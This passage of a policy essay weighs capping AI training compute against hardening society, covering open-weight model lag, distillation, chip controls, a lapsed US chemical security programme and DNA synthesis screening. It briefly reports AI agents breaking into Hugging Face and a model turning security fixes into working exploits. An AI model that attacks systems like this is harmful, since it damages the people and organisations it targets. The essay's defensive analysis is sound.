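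Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collected published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their error bars run from a factor of 1.1 a year to a factor of 300. The capability in the table would keep needing more than 10^25 FLOP for 24 years at the slowest rate and for less than five months at the fastest. The range is wide partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and models reach top scores on most tests too quickly for anyone to follow a long trend. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, which can make progress look faster than it is. The Epoch AI researcher who collected the estimates guesses that the factor is 10, with a range from 2 to 50.

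The gain may also be smaller for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at larger scales, figures from the largest laboratories overstate how fast a hobbyist can catch up. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of the Sanders–Casar threshold.

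A threshold based on training operations can already miss a model as capable as one it covers. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5 × 10^26 operations, but labels the estimate speculative. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148.2 after about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly one eighty-sixth as many.

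If better algorithms explained all of that, g would be about 3,000, which is hard to believe. The estimate for Grok 4 may be wrong, xAI may have used its chips wastefully, and Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models. Whatever the reason, a licence that applied from 10^25 operations would not have covered Kimi K2.5. Nor would it have covered seven other open-weight models released since May 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 4 to 5 × 10^24 operations each.

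### How far behind the open-weight models are

Most people who want a restricted capability will never train a model, because they can wait for somebody to publish one. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had put the lag at three months the previous October. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used the length of the tasks that models can finish to calculate a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

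The newest figures, which run to 3 December 2026, come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models. For each open-weight model, he measures the time from when a closed model first scored as well to the day the open model's weights were released. Most of these lags are between two and six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after only 64 days.

The lag in hacking ability has been longer. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the better model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on the tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. For most of 2025 the gap had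 been six to ten months. The test can be used to compare models, but it is weak evidence of how well they would attack a well-guarded company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders.

AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Open-weight models seem not to have repeated it quickly. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

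By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in its analysis, came out in August, so it was roughly level with the closed models of early 2026, before the April jump. The cyber lag may have stopped shrinking, although Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. A model that lags can still be dangerous, as GLM-5.3 showed in an Epoch AI experiment when it turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

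These lags are measured from one public release to the next. A company may have a capability for months before releasing it, so the lag from when the capability first existed is longer. Someone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 specialised chips. A company can buy or rent those, but a person with a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model of similar ability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that this wait was a year or less.

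### Copying, and laboratories abroad

A thief needs only the file of weights to take a model. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, foreign states and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal it, so security rules are a very important part of a licence. But a rival can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI, a distilled model in an early demonstration kept 97% of the original's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. Any customer who buys access to a model could use its answers this way. A government could make distillation illegal, but the company selling access would still have to identify the copier among millions of paying customers.

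In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. A ban on commercial use would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals who have already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

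Nearly all the largest and best open-weight models now come from China, so for an American licensing law, open release and foreign development are now largely the same problem. If Congress barred American companies from publishing their weights, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek would still publish theirs. Even the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly leave out open ones, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes.

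Published models also give the next developer a head start. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Any group with enough chips and skill could try post-training the published weights in the same way, without repeating the pretraining, which is the part of the work a government is most likely to detect.

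### Uranium and chips

MIRI and others who want a durable restriction take nuclear weapons as their model. The basic physics of a bomb has been in textbooks for decades, and governments have mostly given up trying to keep it secret. They control the material instead. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs, and a typical bomb needs roughly 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that someone with highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope might be able to make a bomb. Producing that much from natural uranium would take several thousand early centrifuges about a year. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal its containers, film the building and wipe surfaces for stray particles, which can reveal enrichment years later.

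Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent of enriched uranium. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest patterns. If the Taiwanese and Dutch governments cooperated, they could require a record of every chip from the factory onwards. Large sites are easy to spot because ten thousand H100s draw roughly 14 megawatts with their cooling, as much as a small town. But a cluster of 16 H100s, the smallest that MIRI's proposed treaty would cover, is harder to detect because it draws only about as much power as half a dozen electric ovens.

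However, the amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, while the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling. If the IAEA's 25 kilograms shrank at the slowest rate in the table, a factor of 3 a year, it would be under one kilogram after three years. An inspection system designed for large enrichment plants would then have to cover sites as small as garages.

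Chips are also harder to interpret than uranium. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so an inspector who finds an undeclared stock has reason for alarm. The same chip can train a forbidden model one month and run a permitted one for customers the next, and the owner can erase the records. Counting chips therefore shows only what a site could do. To check what it did, an authority could require the developer to save the training data and copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of the training on trusted chips, starting from one saved copy, and check whether it produces the next.

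Checking a declared training run would show whether the developer had described it honestly, but it would not reveal a second run on other chips. To find one, the authority would have to make every large site account for all its computing time, including work for private customers. Iraq exploited a similar gap in nuclear inspections in the 1980s, running a secret enrichment programme while inspectors checked the material it had declared. They discovered how far the programme had got only after the Gulf War in 1991.

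Restrictions on AI models differ most from nuclear controls in what happens after a failure. A state that steals enough uranium for one bomb has to steal again or build its own enrichment plant to make a second, so nuclear controls can still work after a small leak. A model's weights can be copied without loss, and those of Kimi K3 fit on a single hard drive, so one leak can supply every attacker who has the chips to run them.

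Control of the chips may not last either. The AI Central newsletter's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* states that Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, though this claim needs better confirmation. If Chinese companies can train competitive models on Chinese chips, Western governments can't control access to the necessary chips by themselves.

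### What it would take to hold longer

Supporters of a restriction can accept most of this and still want a cap on the largest training runs, because a cap can delay new capabilities even if it doesn't keep old ones scarce. Suppose a dangerous capability would need 10^28 operations with today's algorithms, and the law freezes the largest run at 10^26. At g = 3, better algorithms alone would bring the capability within reach after 4.2 years. Without the law, developers would also be using more compute. Pilz and colleagues cite a long-run trend in which the compute used in the largest runs doubled every six months, or quadrupled each year. With both kinds of growth, developers would reach the capability in about 1.9 years, so the freeze would delay it by more than two years. At g = 60, the delay would be only three or four months.

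A freeze might also lower g. Epoch AI argues that some algorithmic advances show their value only in large training runs, and estimates the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Researchers who could not run large experiments would find fewer such advances. Gains from better data and distillation would probably continue, though, and an Epoch AI researcher suspects that better data accounts for much of the recent progress.

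The freeze would have a drawback even for defenders. Pilz and his co-authors describe how smaller developers catch up once the leaders reach a performance ceiling, a level beyond which more compute barely helps. A legal cap would have much the same effect. Pilz's group hope that companies with better models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with worse models exploit them, but under a cap that advantage would gradually disappear. People who expect an uncontrollable superintelligence above the cap will think the loss worthwhile, but those who fear criminals with today's models have much less reason to accept it.

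To keep the cap in force for many years, governments would have to close the other routes as well. Every country with a capable developer would have to ban the open release of models above some level of ability. Some companies are already becoming less open for commercial reasons. Meta went from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. But a ban would also deprive defenders of open models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used the open model GLM instead, as @IT recounts.

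To control chips, the authority would have to track resales and smuggling as well as sales, and inspect ever smaller clusters as efficiency improved. To control training runs abroad, China would have to admit inspectors to its data centres and the United States would have to admit them to its own, including those that do military work. American companies would also have to protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence services while China helped to inspect them. All of this is physically possible, and governments have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. But those inspections covered a few hundred specialised plants, whereas AI data centres serve banks, hospitals and much of the rest of the economy.

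Even complete coverage would leave attackers with whatever models developers had published by then, and better post-training could go on improving those.

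## What hardening means and the case for it

Hardening is meant for cases where restriction has failed and an attacker already has a capable model. Bernardi and colleagues call it adaptation and define it as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Societies have done this with other technologies. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recounts that road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because carmakers fitted seat belts and airbags and governments enforced speed limits.

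### Avoid, defend, remedy

The framework sorts measures by when they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes the harmful act less likely by denying the attacker something he needs or by threatening to punish him. Defence lowers his chance of success if he tries anyway. Remedy limits the damage if he succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues apply this to terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid. They suggest agreements to prosecute the terrorists across borders (avoidance), networks through which operators warn one another of attacks (defence), and backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid (remedy).

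Legislators can also classify hardening measures by what a law would change. Some restrict access to inputs, some strengthen targets, and some prepare for recovery. A rule that chemical suppliers must check their customers restricts an input. A water company that disconnects its pump controls from the internet strengthens a target. A hospital that installs a generator prepares for recovery. These categories roughly match avoidance, defence and remedy, although avoidance also includes the threat of punishment, which restricts no input.

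Restricting an input often means requiring a licence. The European Union, for example, limits the strength at which the public can buy certain explosive precursors, ordinary chemicals that someone could turn into a bomb. Member states may license people with a legitimate use to buy stronger versions of a few of them, including hydrogen peroxide. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Someone who prefers hardening to AI licensing may therefore still support licences, but for a chemical or a laboratory instead of a model.

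A chemical is much easier to license than an AI model because, as with uranium, inspectors can measure it and the amount needed for a bomb stays much the same. But officials still have to decide whether to trust the buyer. Before Anders Breivik bombed Oslo in 2011, killing eight people, he registered a farming business and bought fertiliser as a farmer would. Months before the attack, Norwegian customs had passed his name to the security service because he had bought a small amount of chemicals from a Polish dealer, but the service did not follow it up in time.

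### The rise and lapse of an American chemical programme

The United States ran a large programme of this kind for 16 years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. Companies had to report large holdings of any of about 300 chemicals, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the rest of the process. By 2023, officials had identified about 3,200 of 45,000 sites as high-risk. Each high-risk site wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order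 corrections. They found burglar alarms that nobody monitored, poor control over mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks.

The programme started badly. The Washington Times (2012) reported a congressman's complaint that its staff had not approved any of more than 4,000 plans by the end of 2011. If that is right, the government went more than four years without completing a basic step, whereas open-weight AI models now trail closed ones by months.

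In 2015 the programme began comparing the names of employees and unescorted visitors with the government's terrorist watchlist, a check that companies could not carry out themselves. It vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $8 a person and roughly $300,000 a match. These figures don't measure how many attacks the vetting prevented, if any, because finding someone on the list is not the same as foiling a plot.

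When the programme needed renewal in July 2023, the House voted 409–1 in favour, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, arguing that every company already has an incentive to protect its chemicals (Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023)). He also objected that the rules duplicated other agencies' work and favoured big firms that could afford compliance officers, much as critics of AI licensing expect it to favour the leading laboratories. In a speech that year, quoted in ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024), he said that companies had managed before the programme by insuring their property. But such insurance mainly protects the plant itself. DHS estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site that uses high-risk chemicals, and a release could injure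 far more of them than the owner could compensate.

The law expired on 28 July 2023, and Congress had not renewed it by September. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme within DHS, had been checking about 300 new names a day. Within three months of the expiry, CISA counted more than 25,000 people who had gained access to dangerous chemicals without a check. After four months, it estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired such chemicals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*.

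CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* confirms that the programme was still defunct in the autumn of 2026. CISA offers voluntary help instead, but it has cut most of its on-site assessments. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025. In September 2026 GAO recommended a voluntary form of the watchlist check, but DHS rejected the recommendation. Nobody knows how much danger the lapse has added, because CISA has not assessed its effects and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors can use.

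### Four premises

The failure of one programme does not refute the general argument for hardening, which has four premises:

1. An attacker with an AI model still has to act in the world.
2. The things he needs for that are harder to copy than software.
3. A defence at that point works whatever the source of his capability.
4. Such a defence leaves AI research free.

The first premise is nearly always true of a deliberate attack. It is weaker for a gradual loss of control, in which people have already given the AI system the access it needs.

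The second premise holds for only some attacks. An attacker has to obtain every kilogram of a chemical. But a program that breaks into one kind of industrial controller can be as easy to copy as an AI model, and it may work on every controller of that kind whose owner hasn't fixed the flaw. A cyberattack is limited by the number of unrepaired targets, and there may be thousands. The argument for restricting inputs is therefore much stronger for physical weapons than for hacking, where defenders have to rely on making targets harder to break into and on recovering from attacks.

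The third premise is the best reason to choose hardening when people disagree about AI. A supplier's checks are useful even if the fears about AI are exaggerated, because people have committed chemical attacks without AI.

The fourth premise is true but incomplete, because hardening spares AI researchers by putting the burden on other people, such as farmers, chemists and the owners of small water companies. Most of them have no more to do with terrorism than an AI developer does. Supporters can fairly say that a check on a few hundred chemicals restricts people less than a limit on general-purpose software, but it still restricts them.

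### Kapoor and Narayanan on resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest recent case for this approach in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who largely accepts their view that AI is a "normal technology" and will change the economy slowly because firms take years to reorganise around it. But Thompson thinks its dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because criminals can attack without first reorganising a firm. They base their case on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

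They call the alternative nonproliferation, which means trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. They call a government policy "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

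By that test, their preferred measures are not always ordinary. CFATS imposed precautions before an attack, on companies that had not attacked anyone, so it had two of the three features. Congress had approved it in the usual way, but Congress could approve an AI licence the same way. The export order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 is a much clearer case of what they oppose.

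Their better argument is that nonproliferation is brittle. It relies on a single chokepoint, which a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could remove all at once. The damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences. Resilience spreads defences across many institutions, so one failure does not disable them all. They accept that evaluating models before release can give defenders time, but if restrictions gain only a few months, they want governments to use those months to prepare.

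They also expect restrictions to grow. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Since AI will not be the last powerful technology with both good and bad uses, the government would face the same demand with the next one. They therefore ask people who want restrictions to state in advance where they would stop, which is a fair request. The Sanders–Casar bill partly does this by fixing an initial threshold, though an official could change it every year.

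One of their historical examples is the aftermath of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Within months, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed was much narrower and covered people who knowingly helped a crime. The bomb contained ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, but Congress did not order the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of it until late 2007. The department published a proposed rule in 2011 and issued no final rule in the decade that followed.

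Kapoor and Narayanan cite computer security as evidence that resilience works. Fuzzers, programs that feed strange inputs to other software until it fails, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them for free, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. The transition still caused harm, as when fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping websites in the early years of the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

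The comparison with fuzzers is useful but somewhat understates the danger. A fuzzer finds a fault, but a human must still work out how to exploit it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found a way in and carried out the attack themselves. Defenders can use such agents too, but they will gain little without the staff to act on the findings.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect this work. Restricting a few AI companies can take only an order from the president, and it seems fair because it burdens the firms that create the risk. Resilience requires Congress to legislate and provide money, several agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments to change what they do. In the United States, many people can each block or delay such a programme. CFATS fits this explanation closely, since it had 409 votes in the House but ended because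 of one senator.

They propose that government get better at ordinary policymaking. That would help with much besides AI, but they do not explain how it would happen in time. If government does not improve, their diagnosis is as much a reason not to rely on resilience as it is a reason to invest in it.

### Buterin and defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its size. He wants to favour defence through a programme he calls d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than harmful ones.

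Buterin's (2025) reasons in *d/acc* are partly political. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and that where attack is easy, people either fight until the strongest takes control or give one protector permanent power over everybody. Because a central authority may be the source of the danger, he wants protection that doesn't depend on good people or good AIs being in charge. An air filter is a good example, because it protects everyone in the room and is almost useless as a weapon.

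He imagines filtered air, cheap virus detectors and masks stopping a 2042 pandemic within two months, even though only 60% of people follow the advice. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others, and filtered air reduces that to two. If masks and staying at home then prevent 60% of those infections, each patient infects 0.8 others and the outbreak shrinks. With either measure alone, each patient would still infect more than one other person, and the outbreak would grow.

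Critics in the AI safety field told Buterin that such defences take decades to build, while superintelligence might be a few years away. He found this the most compelling objection to his earlier essay, and his reply moves a long way towards those who would restrict AI development. He first suggests liability for users and developers, and also for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. This would give every hospital and laboratory a reason to secure its machines, but it would also punish some victims of a crime. A small clinic could go bankrupt without having known what to fix.

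Buterin, a leading advocate of defensive technology, would restrict AI in an emergency to gain time for the defences. If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation every week, and no single country could exempt its own chips. He regards both liability and the chip controls as stopgaps, because a computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

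Nouri (2025) proposes a narrower measure, a "digital immune system" of AI trained to recognise a system's normal behaviour and react to departures from it. Banks already use such models to catch fraud within milliseconds. Nouri wants the government to fund similar tools for power grids and DNA manufacturers, and to help small utilities install them.

### What several layers achieve

Supporters of hardening often say that no single defence has to be perfect. Suppose an attacker must get past three checks, each of which misses 10% of attempts, and the checks fail independently. The share of attempts that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one of n such attempts succeeds is

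1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share that gets through. For 100 attempts this is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. With only two checks, p rises to 1% and the chance of at least one success to about 63%. Losing one mediocre check makes a disaster more than six times as likely.

Breivik's purchases show why checks may not fail independently. A convincing farming business would satisfy the fertiliser seller, and it might also satisfy an inspector and a police officer who relied on the same registration. Suppose 1% of attempts have a feature like this that defeats all three checks, and the checks fail independently on the rest. If each check still misses 10% of all attempts, it must miss about 9.1% of the rest. The share that gets through is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091^3, or about 1.07%.

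| Checks, each missing 10% of attempts | Share that gets through | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 63% |
| Three, with a shared weakness in 1% of attempts | 1.07% | 66% |
| Three that always fail together | 10% | Almost 100% |

A weakness shared by the checks that affects one attempt in a hundred does slightly more harm than removing one check. A government with three checks may therefore gain more by making them rely on different evidence than by adding a fourth that requires the same document.

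The attempts are also not independent. If the police arrest everyone who fails a check, each attacker gets only one try, so 100 attempts would require 100 attackers. But if a refused customer can try again elsewhere, one attacker can make all 100 attempts and learn from the refusals. Reporting a suspicious order can therefore matter as much as refusing it.

### Unknown routes, weak suppliers and missing money

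The calculation covers only attackers who face the three checks. The checks do nothing against an attacker who finds an unguarded route, and a more capable AI may be good at finding such routes. This is a serious objection to restricting particular inputs, but it applies much less to recovery. A hospital generator works whether the grid failed because of a familiar attack, a new one or a storm, and air filters remove viruses that nobody has yet identified. But recovery requires survivors with working institutions, so it does not answer someone who expects the first failure to be unrecoverable.

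Attackers can also choose the supplier with the weakest checks. Suppose 20 companies sell a dangerous material. Nineteen miss 10% of bad orders, and one does not check at all. A criminal who picks a company at random succeeds 14.5% of the time, but one who knows which company to use always succeeds. A voluntary scheme that 95% of an industry has joined may therefore protect very little against a well-informed attacker. A law that binds every supplier deals with this problem at home, but it does not cover foreign sellers or anything below the legal threshold. CFATS applied its security standards to only 7% of American chemical facilities.

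The best-supported objection is that nobody pays for the defences. An owner who secures a plant bears the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to neighbours. Climate policy has a similar problem, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that only 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Buterin wants better ways to fund such public goods, including a scheme in which human jurors judge small samples of projects and competing AI models extend their judgements to the rest. Private investors have started to fund defences too. According to 80,000 Hours, Buterin's essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive technology companies. But these start-ups need paying customers, and small towns' water companies often cannot afford their products.

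Public money would help but would not be enough without lasting political support. The terrorist vetting in CFATS cost about $500,000 a year, the chemical industry wanted to keep it, and Congress still let it end.

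## Controlling access to the materials for biological weapons

While Congress let its chemical security programme lapse, support grew for similar checks on made-to-order DNA, largely because of fears about AI. A chemical release harms the people near it, but a contagious pathogen can keep spreading long after the attack. Guarding materials may not stop attackers who lack only knowledge, because AI may supply it. If they also lack materials, equipment and practical skills, a government can still keep some of those from them.

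### What AI can and cannot supply

A chatbot can summarise published research, suggest experimental designs and help a scientist work out why an experiment failed. Until recently, that kind of troubleshooting usually required an experienced colleague. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, writes that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory skills. In the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The test's designers sought questions whose answers are hard to find online, which partly explains the low human score. Answering questions about an experiment is also much easier than doing the experiment.

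More specialised AI can design biological material. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, and the work may lead to new treatments. The article also describes a project in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks linked GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tried over 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. They cut the cost of the ingredients for a standard protein by about 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram, but people still had to keep the laboratory running.

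An attacker still has to get the biological material and suitable equipment, and then do delicate work that scientists mostly learn by practice. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with nerve gas, had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. That history is less reassuring now, because a good AI adviser might have noticed what the cult was doing wrong. Automated laboratories could also supply some of the missing skill, so companies that sell such laboratory services may need to check their customers, as DNA suppliers do.

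### A trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

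The main endpoint was completing the whole core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) managed it, against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is only weak evidence about whether AI helped. Even if AI had truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had about a three in four chance of finding no statistically significant difference.

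The results for the separate tasks are somewhat more informative, since many more people completed them. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the effect may have been anything from reducing the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

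SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. This makes the trial less reassuring, because a better model may well give fewer wrong answers, even if it can't give a beginner manual skill. The participants used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

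AI developers have reached more worrying conclusions about their newer models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI began treating its leading models as "High" in biological capability in July 2025 as a precaution, without definite evidence that they could help a novice cause severe harm.

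These are companies' judgements of their own products, based on much less direct evidence than a laboratory trial. Still, Anthropic's judgement is compatible with the trial's result because they concern different people. Someone with training and a laboratory can recognise bad advice and carry out good advice, while a beginner often can't do either. If AI mainly helps skilled people, it mainly helps those whom a DNA supplier will find hardest to tell from honest customers.

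### How a supplier checks an order

Laboratories around the world order DNA online. A customer sends a supplier a sequence of letters representing DNA's four chemical bases, and the supplier makes the molecule and posts it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about this trade to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, and suppliers used it voluntarily.

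*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that an order for synthetic DNA or RNA is a useful time for a check because the supplier learns both what the customer wants and who the customer is. Screening these orders usually has five steps.

1. Sequence check: software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
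2. Customer check: the supplier confirms the buyer's identity and, for a sequence of concern, looks for a legitimate reason to have it.
3. Human review: a specialist examines any match and decides whether it is a real danger, a harmless relative or a false alarm.
4. Decision: the supplier fills the order, asks for more information, or refuses and reports it.
5. Record: the supplier keeps the details of the order so that investigators can find them later.

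The third step is necessary because malicious orders are so rare that most flagged orders are harmless. A supplier might receive 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious. If its software catches that order but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff have about 1,000 orders to examine. At half an hour each, that takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time. If the company instead refused every flagged order, it would turn away hundreds of scientists, including some developing vaccines against the pathogens in question.

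Reviewers have no common standard for checking customers. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA supplier complains that deciding whether a customer has a legitimate need can be subjective, and asks for objective standards that an auditor could apply. The article also argues that screening is practical because responsible companies already do it. A voluntary system is weak, however, because companies that don't screen face no consequences.

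The software also needs regular updates. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software failed to recognise some proteins that AI had redesigned, and its makers improved it before the paper appeared. As Hindustan Times notes, a system that passes a test today may not be adequate in a year, so somebody has to pay for updates and check that suppliers install them.

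The sequence check and the customer check rely on different evidence, so they are less likely to fail together. But both are weaker against a scientist employed at a legitimate institution, who may have a plausible reason for the order, leaving the supplier only suspicion as grounds for refusing it. In that case, keeping a record of the order may matter more than being able to refuse it, because a scientist who knows that investigators could trace the material takes a greater risk by misusing it.

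### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. An executive order of May 2025 had called for the policy, which came 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same rule covers benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

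To qualify, a supplier must check every order of 50 bases or more with a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

A government framework from April 2024 made screening a condition of research funding. The order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office. The framework had been due to become stricter on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have had to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble an entry on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) found in *New DNA Screening Standard Has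 No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply the new test.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stretch to check | 200 bases, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 bases |
| Choice of screening software | The supplier's | The supplier's, from systems that NIST has verified |
| Evidence that a supplier complies | Mostly its own statement | Certification, with tests by NIST |
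| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Supplier reports them | Screening system reports flagged orders directly; supplier reports unresolved concerns |

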